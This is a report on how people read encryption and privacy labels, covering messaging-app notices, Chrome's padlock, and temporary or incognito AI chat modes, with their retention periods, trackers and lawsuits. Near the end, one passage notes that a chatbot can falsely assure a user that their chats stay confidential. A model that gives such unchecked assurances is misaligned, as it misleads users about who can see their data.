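In September 2019, the researchers surveyed 461 Americans with no programming skills. They told participants about TextLight, an invented encrypted messenger, and asked what six parties could do to its users: a TextLight employee, the phone company, a hacker who had broken into TextLight's servers, a government agency, someone holding the user's unlocked phone, and someone who had installed malware on it. For each party, participants rated on a five-point scale whether it could read messages, change them, impersonate the user, or see that the user had sent a message. Each participant then read one text and answered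 the questions again.

Five of the texts were short, and each made a single point about encryption. Two were medium-length, and one long text covered everything. A control text described TextLight without mentioning privacy or security.

The long text worked fairly well. Compared with the control, it reduced participants' belief that TextLight's employees or the government could intercept messages (by about one point on the scale) and increased their belief that malware could (by about two-thirds of a point). Participants learned more about malware from the short text on unlocked phones and malware than from the long text, and more about what a phone company can see from the short text on metadata. Most participants already knew that someone holding their unlocked phone could read their messages.

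Two of the short texts described the protection but not its limits. One explained that only the sender and recipient can read a message, and the other compared encryption to a lock and key. Their readers tended slightly to think that the encryption also hid metadata from TextLight, the phone company and the government, though the trend was not statistically significant. Similarly, readers of Firefox's mobile text thought "tracking protection" included protection from employers and governments.

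For the second study, the researchers built TextLight, a renamed version of Signal, and rotated all five short texts through it, hoping the full set would not oversell the encryption. Sixty-one people used the app for about three weeks in spring 2020, 32 with the texts and 29 without. The texts appeared in gray inside a conversation, as a banner above the list of chats, or on the profile page. Participants in the group with texts were shown a text about 19 times on average.

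People who had seen the texts did not show measurably better understanding. The one significant difference between the groups was that they were less likely to correctly believe that the company's employees could see metadata. Akgul and colleagues took this as a sign that short messages can oversell encryption. It could also be chance, because they made 18 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 comes out significant by luck alone. The lack of improvement is weak evidence too, because a study with about 30 people in each group can reliably detect only large effects.

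Interviews with 19 people help explain what went wrong. Thirteen remembered the messages without a prompt, but few had read them carefully. Four said they had ignored the messages, and another seven had apparently stopped noticing the content. One took them for "some type of generic welcoming message". Eight thought the text was always the same. Nine gave answers that at least partly contradicted the messages, including one who thought the company could read chats and might let the government see them through the proper legal channels.

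Participants could tap a message to read the long text, and 18 of the 32 did so at least once, according to the app's logs. It was on their screens for an average of 19 seconds in total over the three weeks. The researchers had planned a full-screen notice but dropped it after people in a trial run found it annoying and several mistook it for a glitch. They later thought the full-screen notice might have been the better choice.

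The setting may have made the messages easier to ignore. Participants chatted with researchers about hobbies and the news, under instructions not to share anything private. Someone about to send a medical result to a friend has more reason to read a line about who can see it. But people see most such notices during ordinary conversations, so the result would probably be similar in a real app.

### Words, icons and animations

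An app's description can affect how much people trust it, but a more precise encryption term may have less effect. In *From “Secure” to “Military-Grade”*, Akgul, Abu-Salma and colleagues (2021) varied a messaging app's description in a study with 357 participants. When the description included "encrypted" or "military-grade encrypted", people considered the app more appropriate for private matters. "End-to-end encrypted" had no such effect, although it is the only one of the three terms that specifies whom the encryption keeps out. "Military-grade" also made using the app seem more paranoid. A company that mainly wants to reassure people therefore has some reason to choose a vaguer term.

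Icons and animations did no better than text. *On the Limited Impact of Visualizing Encryption* (Stransky, Wermke and colleagues, 2021) compared six short texts, three icons and three animations of the encryption process in five online studies with 683 participants. A simple statement that messages are "encrypted" was sufficient. The icons made people's perceptions of the app worse. The animations conveyed the idea of encryption but made no significant difference to how trustworthy, secure or private people thought the app was. People's existing expectations and the app's reputation mattered more than anything on the screen.

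These two studies measured how secure an app seemed, not whether people knew what the app protected. Someone who wrongly believes that encryption stops malware would rate the app highly, and that rating would count as a success. Herbert and colleagues cite advice to build trust by telling users that something is encrypted. This message might reduce doubt, but it doesn't tell users about metadata, backups or a phone left on a table.

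### Labels that users cannot check

Relying on an app's reputation is understandable, because users have no practical way to test the label. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept the keys to customers' meetings on its own servers, which could have let it access the meetings' content. Participants would have seen and heard the same meeting if the encryption had been end to end.

Zoom paid no fine in the settlement. It agreed to set up a security program, have an outside assessor review it every two years, and stop misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. Someone who doubted Zoom's label in 2019 had good reason to. In a survey of the kind described above, that doubt would have counted as a wrong answer, because answers are scored as if the encryption works as promised.

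In a current dispute of this kind, WhatsApp users from several countries allege that Meta can read and store their encrypted chats, which Meta denies. In July 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed their suit because it gave too little detail about how its whistleblowers knew what they alleged. She allowed the plaintiffs to revise the complaint, according to 中财网's *Meta WhatsApp隐私案胜诉 法官驳回集体诉讼* (2026). She also refused Meta's request to penalize them, because the evidence did not fully rule out that the whistleblowers were right. In late September another motion to dismiss was pending against the amended complaint, according to Levine's *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (2026).

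*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* points out that the company that carries the messages typically also supplies the software that encrypts them. Most users therefore have to rely on someone else's assurance that the encryption works, as they do with newer protections such as Meta's Incognito Chat for AI conversations.

This makes an accurate label difficult to write. To convince doubters, a company has to describe the protection in strong terms, as in TextLight's "Nobody in between can see the content of your messages". A more trusting reader may overlook the word "content" and conclude that nobody knows whom they are writing to. The long TextLight message addressed this by giving the protection first and then the limits, and it worked on people the researchers had paid to read it. Nobody has shown that a text short enough for a chat window also works.

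## The browser padlock: why Chrome removed it

Since the 1990s, web browsers have used a small padlock icon to mark an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to a website, an even shorter message about encryption than the one TextLight used. In 2023 Google dropped the padlock from Chrome's address bar, partly because many people took it as a sign that the website itself was safe.

Before showing the padlock, a browser checks the website's certificate, a digital file from an organization called a certificate authority. To get an ordinary certificate, a website's owner only has to prove control of the domain, such as example.com. The padlock therefore meant that nobody along the way could read or alter the data, and that the data was going to the domain in the address bar. It didn't mean the domain's owner was honest. A fraudster who registers an address like my-bank-login.example can get a valid certificate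 for it, and the browser will then send the victim's password to the fraudster over an encrypted connection.

### What people took the padlock to mean

*It builds trust with the customers*, by Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey that asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant and let them choose several answers. About 74% chose "the website is secure", 70% chose a secure connection, and 51% thought it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11% expected just a secure connection, while 59% expected a secure connection and other kinds of protection, and 30% expected only other kinds.

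Google later cited the 11% as the share of people who understood the icon. This scoring is harsh, because it counted someone as wrong if they knew about the encryption but also ticked "the website is secure" as a loose way of saying the same thing. The 51% are harder to excuse, since a fake banking site works by getting people to enter their data.

An earlier survey found far less confusion. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) used a Chrome extension to ask 733 people, just after they had loaded an HTTPS page, to say in their own words what the green padlock meant. Almost all mentioned security, 40% referred to the connection, and only about 3% said the padlock meant the website was trustworthy. Many had heard of the survey through technology news sites, so they probably knew more than most users. People answering in their own words may also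 leave out some of what they believe, while a list of options can prompt them to tick meanings they wouldn't have thought of. The true share who overtrusted the padlock is probably somewhere between the two results.

### Bank customers who didn't miss it

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether 67 customers of one bank, most of them university students, would react if the padlock disappeared. The participants logged in to the bank's website several times to look up small facts, such as the date of their last statement, while the researchers made the connection look less and less safe.

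The researchers first removed the padlock and the letters "https". At the next login, they also removed a picture each customer had chosen in advance, which the bank told customers to look for before typing a password. A notice in its place said the bank was upgrading the feature. At the last login, a full-page browser warning replaced the password page and advised people to close the website.

Twenty-eight participants used their own bank accounts, and the other 39 played the role of a fictional doctor and used a test account. The table covers everyone whose behavior the researchers could confirm at each step.

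| What changed | Own account: still entered password | Playing a role: still entered password |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Customer's picture also missing | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |

The missing padlock did not stop anyone from entering a password. The pictures may have contributed by giving customers something else to check. Several companies told customers that it was safe to log in if they saw their picture, although an attacker between the customer and the bank could copy the picture. One participant said he ignored the final warning because he then saw the right picture.

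These results show that people don't notice when a padlock is missing, but seeing one could apparently still reassure them on a dangerous site. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more participants clicked on links in fraudulent emails or entered passwords on fake sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

### Why role-playing distorts studies of trust

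People who risked their own accounts were more careful at the warning page than people playing a role, though the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. Over the whole sequence, a gap this large between the own-account customers and all the role players would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Schechter and colleagues left out the role players whose instructions mentioned security. They also excluded three own-account customers who said they had entered their passwords at the warning page, because the software had recorded no password. Counting those three would raise the share of own-account customers who entered their passwords there to 11 of 25, or 44%.

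Even so, the problem is serious for research on overtrust, which often has to infer what people believe from what they do. Suppose a researcher asks participants to discuss an invented patient's diagnosis with a chatbot, and most of them type it into a temporary chat. They may believe that nobody else can read the chat, or they may not care whether anyone does, because the patient isn't real. The study would count both as overtrust and so overstate how common overtrust is.

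Asking participants to care doesn't reliably solve this. Among role players told that the doctor worried about his password, 12 of 17 entered it despite the warning, compared with 10 of 18 who weren't told this. Schechter and colleagues think role-playing may still work for comparing two designs, since everyone in the study plays the same role. Answers to questions about beliefs, like those about Brian's browser, depend less on participants having something to lose.

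Using real accounts doesn't make a laboratory realistic either. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Patrick (2007) argued that the researchers in the bank study misjudged how people behave when they take part in research, and so overestimated how often people ignore these signs in real life. The participants were in a Harvard building, were being paid $25, and had signed a form promising that the researchers would not record sensitive information. Schechter and colleagues acknowledged that this could have made people feel safer than usual. But a customer at home with a bill to pay has more reason to continue past a warning.

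### Two attempts to make the address bar clearer

Felt and colleagues also tried to design a better indicator. They tested eight shapes in five colors with 1,000 Americans and found no clear winner for a secure connection, though the padlock and the shield did best. They kept the padlock partly because browser users had already learned to look for it.

The researchers then tested seven wordings for each of three icons with 6,462 people. They asked how safe the website seemed, what might go wrong there and what people would do next. For the padlock they chose "Secure". Of those who saw this version, 65% picked none of the listed dangers, which included malware and someone stealing what they typed. HTTPS doesn't stop a website from installing malware. "Encrypted" describes the protection more precisely but made people warier. With that wording, 56% picked none of the dangers, and 28% said they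 would leave the site, compared with 17% for "Secure".

Felt and colleagues counted a wording as successful if it made people feel safe on an HTTPS page, so their test favored a word that fit the common misunderstanding. They recognized that people took the signs to be about security in general. The studies that measured how secure a messaging app seemed had the same weakness.

Google's other attempt concerned company names. For some websites, browsers showed the owner's legal name, such as "PayPal, Inc.", next to the padlock. The owner had to buy a more expensive "extended validation" certificate and go through extra checks. In principle, the name told users who owned the site, which the padlock alone did not.

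In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether anyone used the company names Chrome displayed. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the names from 1% of users of its standard version. The researchers compared them with another 1% who still saw the names, with millions of installations in each group. These people were using their own accounts for their own purposes, not role-playing or taking part in a laboratory study.

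Users behaved almost the same with and without the names. They submitted forms at nearly the same rate (43.45% with the names and 43.49% without), and they left pages, downloaded files and let Chrome fill in their credit card details about as often. The one clear difference was that people who saw a name opened the menu behind it more often, on 0.25% of page loads compared with 0.02%. Some may have clicked by accident, because the name made a larger target. Among the 20 most popular sites with such certificates, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits.

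The data couldn't show whether someone had become suspicious and typed a throwaway password. The websites were also genuine, so users were right to continue. But an exact copy of one of them without the company name would probably have fooled most users.

Thompson and colleagues then showed 1,180 people a Google login page at a tinyurl.com address. About 85% identified the website as Google, and only 13% correctly named it from the address. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, most meant to draw attention to the real domain, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in. One person felt very comfortable because the address looked "like a Google page should". Even someone who fully understands the padlock gets little help from it if they don't read the domain, because it only indicates a secure connection to that domain.

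*Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Chrome would move company names into the menu behind the padlock. The certificate industry's PKI Consortium objected in *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), arguing that consumers can't have privacy without knowing which websites are asking for their passwords and card numbers. The argument is reasonable, even though the industry profits from selling the certificates that supply these names. But hardly anyone seemed to use the names to check who was asking.

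### When the fake sites got padlocks too

The padlock was once decent evidence that a website was honest, though it was never meant to be. Criminals who ran phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, rarely bothered to get certificates. That changed as certificates became free and easy to get. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2017), the security company PhishLabs examined 54,631 phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and found HTTPS on almost a quarter, up from less than 3% a year earlier. PhishLabs' *Abuse of HTTPS on Nearly Three-Fourths of All Phishing Sites* later put the share at 74%, and a slide presentation by von Zezschwitz and colleagues cites a PhishLabs figure of 82.7% for early 2021.

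The padlock became much weaker evidence that a page was not a phishing page. Felt and colleagues reported that in 2016 more than half of all page loads used HTTPS, while fewer than 3% of phishing sites did. A padlock was therefore at least 16 times as common on an ordinary page as on a phishing site. By 2023, more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. Combined with the 2021 phishing figure, that makes the padlock only about 1.15 times as common on ordinary pages. The comparison is crude because it mixes page loads with sites, but the decline is clear, and people who had learned to look for the padlock were following advice that no longer worked.

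The padlock also became less informative, since users learn little about any one page from a sign that appears on 19 out of 20. Google made both arguments when it announced the change in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The post called the padlock a leftover from a time when HTTPS was rare, cited the 11% figure and added that nearly all phishing sites now used HTTPS. It also pointed to FBI advice from 2019, which iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* quotes: "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon".

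By then Chrome had been removing positive security signs for years. *It's been a really long time coming* (Helme, 2023) lists the word "Secure", the green color and the "https://" in the address bar. Chrome 117 was to replace the padlock with a "tune" icon, a picture of sliders that many apps use for settings. Google chose it because it doesn't suggest trustworthiness and looks easier to click. The padlock remained inside the menu, next to the information about the connection. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Google planned to remove it altogether.

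Removing a familiar sign can cause undertrust, at least at first. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed participants a picture of an unfamiliar but legitimate online shop. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with the tune icon and 50% with no icon. Among those who saw the tune icon and mentioned the missing padlock, 21% would have continued at first, and 78% would have continued after they read in the menu that the connection was secure. The researchers considered this a good result because the shop was legitimate. But the menu's text didn't cover whether the shop was honest, so these people may still have taken a secure connection as a sign of an honest shop, even though the text was more accurate than the padlock.

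### Warning about the exception

Chrome still labels unencrypted websites "Not secure". Slides by Thompson and colleagues compare this warning to a "check engine" light on a car's dashboard, and the padlock to a light that reads "engine OK". Drivers would soon stop noticing a light that was on whenever the car worked.

This approach works only if the problem is rare and the product can detect it. In 2013, when only 14% of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS, a warning on every unencrypted page would have appeared most of the time. To avoid frightening people, Felt and colleagues wanted to introduce the "Not secure" label gradually, starting with private browsing windows. OpenAI now takes a similar approach with its "Elevated Risk" labels on some ChatGPT features.

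Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings over signs that users have to notice for themselves. The usual objection is that people get used to warnings too. Schechter and colleagues expected that people who often saw warning pages would grow complacent about them. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) report that users clicked through 70% of one kind of security warning in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. Chrome's high rate doesn't prove that people had tired of the warnings, since they may have ignored them from the start, and the gap between the browsers suggests that design could matter a good deal. Thompson and colleagues also note that people click through warnings less often in real life than in laboratories, and that a redesign of Chrome's warnings reduced the rate.

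In the bank study, none of 63 people stopped when the padlock disappeared, but 27 of 57 stopped at the full-page warning. The warning always came last, so the first two changes may have made people suspicious, but it was also the only one of the three that was hard to overlook.

Users can still read too much into the absence of a warning. About 6% of the people who judged the online shop mentioned seeing no warning. Chrome can check whether a connection is encrypted, but it has no comparable test for whether a shop will deliver the goods.

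## Temporary and incognito AI chats: what stays exposed

A browser's private window deletes records from the user's device, but a chatbot's records are on the company's servers, so its private mode has to work differently. The company can leave a conversation out of the user's list of past chats, keep it out of training data, stop the chatbot from remembering it, and delete its own copy sooner. Companies combine these four measures in different ways under similar names.

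### What the companies promise

Users who don't want ChatGPT's temporary chat to draw on existing memories can pick "Unpersonalized" before they start. Even then, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety and security, for example to help ChatGPT respond more safely in rare, high-risk situations. Turning off memory doesn't disable this. Using that information may well be the right choice when someone is in danger, but few people would guess from the word "Unpersonalized" that it can happen.

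Users can also give up the protection with one click. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, even if it began unpersonalized. OpenAI may then train on it if the account's settings allow this, and ChatGPT may draw on it in later conversations. Saving the chat may also add some uploaded files to a separate library, and OpenAI says they stay there even if the user later deletes the chat. Someone who saves a chat just to reread a medical answer may not expect any of this.

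The table compares ChatGPT's mode with three others. Google added temporary threads to AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, on November 17, 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Google's AI Mode | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the mode | Temporary chat | Temporary chat | Temporary thread | Incognito chat |
| In the user's history | Only if saved | No | No | No, and the user can't save it |
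| Shapes later chats | Only if saved | No | No | No |
| Used to train models | Only if saved and the account's settings allow it | No | Not mentioned in Google's summary | No |
| Company's copy | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | Not mentioned in Google's summary | 30 days, or longer if an Enterprise customer chooses |

The details for Gemini come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and those for Claude from Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. The summary line of Google's *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (2026) offers "private searches", a clean history and no personalization. With "private searches", Google returns to the vaguer kind of wording it dropped from Chrome after the Incognito lawsuit.

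The modes also differ in what information about the user the chatbot can access when a conversation begins. *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a temporary thread in AI Mode ignores the user's past preferences. This matters because ordinary AI Mode can now draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos. *Google adds temporary chats to AI Mode in Search* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes the session as detached from the user's account. Claude doesn't use its memory in an incognito chat, but it can still read the preferences and custom styles in the user's profile, including any profession or health condition the user once wrote there.

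In all four modes, the company's servers process the text of the conversation, whereas Meta says that even Meta can't read its Incognito Chat.

### Exceptions to the time limits

Retention periods matter most when someone else wants the conversation. If a lawyer learns on Friday about a chat from Monday, Gemini's copy would normally be gone, but the lawyer would still have more than three weeks to get a court order for ChatGPT's copy. Gemini's mode therefore protects users much better against a lawsuit already under way, but users can't tell this from the name because both modes are called "temporary chat".

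The normal retention periods have exceptions, and some are long. Google may have people review temporary chats to protect the company, its users and the public, but not to improve its AI. Google says it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, and its general description of human review makes no exception for temporary ones. If that rule covers temporary chats, Google could keep a reviewed one for up to three years instead of 72 hours.

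According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company similarly keeps chats from personal accounts for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violating its usage policy, and keeps the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven. For commercial accounts, Anthropic states explicitly that it deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless its systems have flagged them. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data connected with that feedback for five years.

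Each of these exceptions is defensible on its own, since a company needs some way to investigate abuse. But people often choose a private mode to discuss something sensitive, and some sensitive subjects are presumably more likely than everyday ones to trigger an automated filter. The 30-day figure may therefore be least reliable for some of the users who care about it most.

On work accounts, employers can also access some temporary and incognito chats. The owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can export incognito chats along with the organization's other data. OpenAI's eligible Enterprise customers have 30-day access to temporary chats, even if they have set a different retention period for their workspace.

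Claude at least mentions this inside the product. Classmethod's *Claude Secret Chat and Data Governance* quotes a note in the incognito window: "Chat history is still visible to your admin." The browser research gives some reason to think such a note could work, since people made far fewer errors about what employers could see when the text mentioned employers. The note is short, names the person who can see the chat and appears where the user is about to type. It also avoids the "might still be visible" wording that annoyed the London interviewees.

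### When a court stopped the deletions

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, until the court decided differently. The order applied even when a user had asked OpenAI to delete a chat or a privacy law required deletion. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organizations had brought similar claims. The news organizations argued that the conversations OpenAI was deleting could contain evidence, such as cases where ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

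The order covered temporary chats, since OpenAI would normally have deleted those too. It applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to most developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It exempted Enterprise and Edu customers, and developers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. So mainly ordinary users and small teams lost the 30-day limit.

OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, about four and a half months after it began, and Wang formally lifted it on October 9. OpenAI then returned to deleting temporary chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep the data already preserved under the order. Temporary chats from the summer of 2025 therefore had no fixed deletion date.

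Preserving temporary chats in 2025 increased the risk that someone would eventually read them, but did not in itself expose them. OpenAI said it stored the preserved conversations separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access them. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but these dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order.

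OpenAI's help pages still leave users to infer that temporary chats may be kept longer than 30 days. OpenAI states an exception for security and legal obligations for saved chats that users delete, but not for the 30-day retention of temporary chats. A court can extend both periods, and OpenAI could repeat the exception in one sentence.

A change of ownership can also affect what happens to stored conversations. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said user data would pass to the winning bidder along with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval. TechSpot had reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

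A short retention period protects users against a service's future owners as well as its present ones, because a buyer can't acquire copies of chats that no longer exist. Character.AI's users apparently did not have that option, since the service had no private mode when *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 popular chatbots.

### What reaches advertising and analytics companies

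The researchers in that study mainly wanted to find out which outside companies receive data while someone uses a chatbot. They created a new account on each of the 20 services, typed "pregnancy test near me" into an ordinary chat, and recorded everything the Chrome browser sent. They chose this prompt because it combines a health question with a hint about the user's location. They then searched the recordings for the prompt, words from it, the chat's web address or ID number, and the account holder's name and email address, including scrambled or compressed versions of these.

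Seven of the services offered a private mode: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen and Mistral. The researchers sent the same prompt again in a private chat on each of them.

In ordinary chats, 17 of the 20 services contacted at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Microsoft Clarity readable text from the prompt and the answer. Clarity is a session replay tool, which records what appears on a web page, including any chatbot conversation, so that the website's owner can study how visitors use it.

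Most services exposed less than this. Fifteen sent out the chat's address or ID, which doesn't reveal the text but lets the recipient link other information to the same conversation. On Claude and Mistral, Intercom's customer support tool received the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loaded. Intercom also received the page title, which on Claude included a word from the prompt.

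Private chats looked much better than ordinary ones. Counting each combination of a chatbot and an outside web domain as one pair, the researchers found 178 pairs in ordinary chats and 13 in private chats. The 13 pairs involved only three outside companies, Datadog, Mapbox and Google. In the private chats, no outside company received the content or identity information the researchers were looking for.

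This is good evidence that private modes reduce tracking, but the drop from 178 to 13 exaggerates the effect. The 178 pairs come from all 20 services, while only seven could contribute to the 13. SeaArt, which has no private mode, contacted 13 advertising companies in one ordinary session. Gemini has a private mode but had no outside contacts for it to remove, because the researchers counted Google Analytics as part of Google. A fair comparison would set the 13 pairs against the pairs from ordinary chats on the same seven services.

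The researchers also started recording private chats only when the private session opened, to keep traffic from the ordinary page out of the results. But real users pass through that page first. If Intercom's tool receives the user's name and email address whenever Claude's chat page loads, it may receive them a few seconds before the user clicks the icon for an incognito chat, and the recording would not show this. The finding therefore covers the private session and not the whole visit, although it's still reassuring about what the user types.

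Browser recordings also can't show what a chatbot company does with data once it arrives, including whether it forwards the data from its own servers to an advertiser's. Some services already send analytics data to their own web addresses first. Microsoft's Copilot does this with Clarity, and Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send data connected with the analytics tools Datadog and Statsig to chatgpt.com. They counted such traffic as the company's own. They tested no phone apps, and each result comes from a single session with a single prompt.

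Companies don't seem to promote the protection the study found. The text they show when a user opens a private chat is mostly about retention, training and personalization, and doesn't mention tracking. Someone worried about advertisers could reasonably conclude that the mode doesn't help them and stay in an ordinary chat. This would be undertrust caused by the vendor's omission. It might also affect how users rate such controls.

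Privacy policies are an incomplete guide to who receives users' data. All 20 services disclosed that they may use or collect data for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight did not name the outside companies that the researchers observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Clarity, the one that received the conversation itself, so reading their lists would have given users false reassurance.

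### What Doe v. Perplexity alleged

A lawsuit alleges that Perplexity's private mode offered no privacy protection. David Noel, a Utah man, filed the proposed class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google on March 31, 2026, as *Doe v. Perplexity*. It became *Noel v. Perplexity* after a judge refused to let him remain anonymous. Noel said he had asked the chatbot about retirement savings, taxes and share trades, believing the conversations were private.

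According to PPC Land's *Lawsuit claims Perplexity shared AI chat data with Google and Meta secretly*, Noel alleged that tracking code on Perplexity's website and in its app sent Meta and Google the first prompt of every conversation, follow-up questions that users clicked, and their email addresses. He also alleged that the trackers collected each conversation's web address, which for people without a subscription contained the first prompt and a link to the whole conversation.

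According to Noel, Incognito mode did not stop any of this. Batt (2026), in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, quotes the notice that Perplexity allegedly showed in that mode, which said that users' threads would not save to their history and would "expire after 24 hours". The complaint called the mode a "sham", but even on Noel's account both statements may have been accurate, since they cover only the user's history and how long a thread lasts, not whether trackers sent the conversation elsewhere. The misleading part would have been the mode's name and what the notice left out.

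Perplexity's communications chief told Redwood City Pulse that the company had not been served with a lawsuit matching the description, so it could not verify the claims. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, Google said the businesses that collect such data are responsible for handling it and for telling users about it. Neither reply establishes whether the alleged transfers took place.

Noel's allegations and the tracking study seem to contradict each other, but they cover different periods and different routes:

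| | Noel's allegations | Measurements by Jazlan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 7, 2022 to February 4, 2026 (proposed class) | Around April 2026 |
| Where | Website and phone app, with and without an account, plus transfers between servers | Website only, in Chrome, with one new account |
| Ordinary Perplexity chats | Prompts, email addresses and chat addresses reached Meta and Google | A scrambled email address and a cookie with a visitor ID reached the advertising technology company Singular, but no prompt or chat address reached any outside company |
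| Incognito Perplexity chats | The same information reached Meta and Google | No content or identity information reached any outside company |
| Status | No court has ruled on them | Observed in the recorded traffic |

Both accounts could be right if Perplexity removed trackers between February and April, or if the data traveled by a route the researchers couldn't observe. Noel alleged that Perplexity used Meta's Conversions API, which sends information from a company's servers straight to Meta's. The allegations could also be wrong.

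The researchers found no conversation content leaving Perplexity in either ordinary or Incognito chats. Incognito therefore had none to block, and the study is weaker evidence about the mode than it first appears. Incognito did stop Singular from receiving the scrambled email address and the cookie with a visitor ID. This is a real gain because the same email address produces the same code on every website, so companies can use the code to recognize a person despite the scrambling.

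Noel's lawyers withdrew the case on May 1, 2026, and the court closed it five days later. PPC Land quotes Kayne McGladrey, a cybersecurity commentator, as saying the withdrawal felt "tactical rather than final". By early December, there was no sign that Noel had refiled the case.

A newer suit against Perplexity concerns data sent to Perplexity itself. Two Californians sued on November 27, 2026, over the setting in its Comet browser that controls access to the user's browsing history. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) reports that they allege Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they turned the setting off. Such addresses can include search terms. No court has tested these claims either.

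Batt points out that companies could avoid all of the claims in Noel's case by actively asking users for informed consent before sharing their conversations. She also notes that a chatbot, unlike a browser, can falsely assure a user that everything they type will stay confidential, and it isn't yet clear what legal consequences this would have for the company. A user who wonders what a temporary chat protects against may well ask the chatbot instead of looking for the help page, and get an answer that nobody at the company has checked.

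## How chatbot users rate nine privacy controls

A chatbot's privacy controls may let users start a temporary chat, delete a conversation later, keep it out of training data, or turn off the chatbot's memory. Jabari Kwesi of Duke University and three colleagues studied how people judge these controls in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, published in July 2026.

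To identify existing privacy controls, the researchers first searched Apple's App Store in August and September 2025 and narrowed 568 listings to 344 chatbot apps. They examined the most popular tenth, then random batches of the rest until they stopped finding new controls. Together, the 87 apps they examined offered non-paying users nine kinds of control.

The researchers then recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant read about four of the nine controls and imagined using a chatbot to talk about anxiety, depression or a difficult relationship. They rated how each control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they would expect the chatbot to be. The topic made no significant difference to the ratings.

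### Ratings compared with deletion

Kwesi and colleagues compared every control with "delete conversation", the most common one in the apps, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.25 means a control's odds of getting a high rating were a quarter of the odds for deletion. For example, if four in five people rated deletion above some point on the scale (odds of 4 to 1), about half would rate the other control above it (odds of 1 to 1).

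In the table, "n.s." marks ratings that did not differ significantly from those for deletion.

| Control | What the user can do | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete conversation | Permanently delete chosen chats from the account history | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete account and data | Permanently delete the account and all stored data | 1.07 (n.s.) | 1.11 (n.s.) | 0.74 (n.s.) |
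| Anonymous chat | Choose whether a chat is saved to the account history | 0.71 (n.s.) | 0.62 | 0.81 (n.s.) |
| Optional login | Use the chatbot without an account | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sharing controls | Choose whether chats are private or publicly shareable | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Memory toggle | Stop the chatbot recalling earlier conversations | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 (n.s.) |
| Multifactor login | Require a code or fingerprint as well as a password | 0.40 | 1.05 (n.s.) | 0.57 |
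| Training opt-out | Choose whether chats are used to train the model | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Local-only processing | Choose whether the AI runs on the device or in the cloud | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

"Anonymous chat" is the closest match to the temporary and incognito chats that companies now offer. People were about as willing to use a chatbot with anonymous chat as one with deletion, though they felt less protected. A chat that stays out of the history spares users from coming across their past distress again, which fifty participants said they liked. One compared it to being able to "scream into the void", and another wanted to avoid a "cringe archive".

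Participants felt as protected by multifactor authentication as by deletion, but they were less willing to use a chatbot that had it, partly because someone in distress may not have the energy for an extra login step. A rating of perceived protection alone would have missed this difference.

### A ratio below 1 can still be an improvement

The odds ratios compare each control with deletion, not with having no control at all. The rating questions did ask about the change "compared to not having this control", but the ratios don't show that change. The paper's description of local-only processing as producing "the largest decrease in willingness to use" could therefore be misread to mean that people would prefer a chatbot without it.

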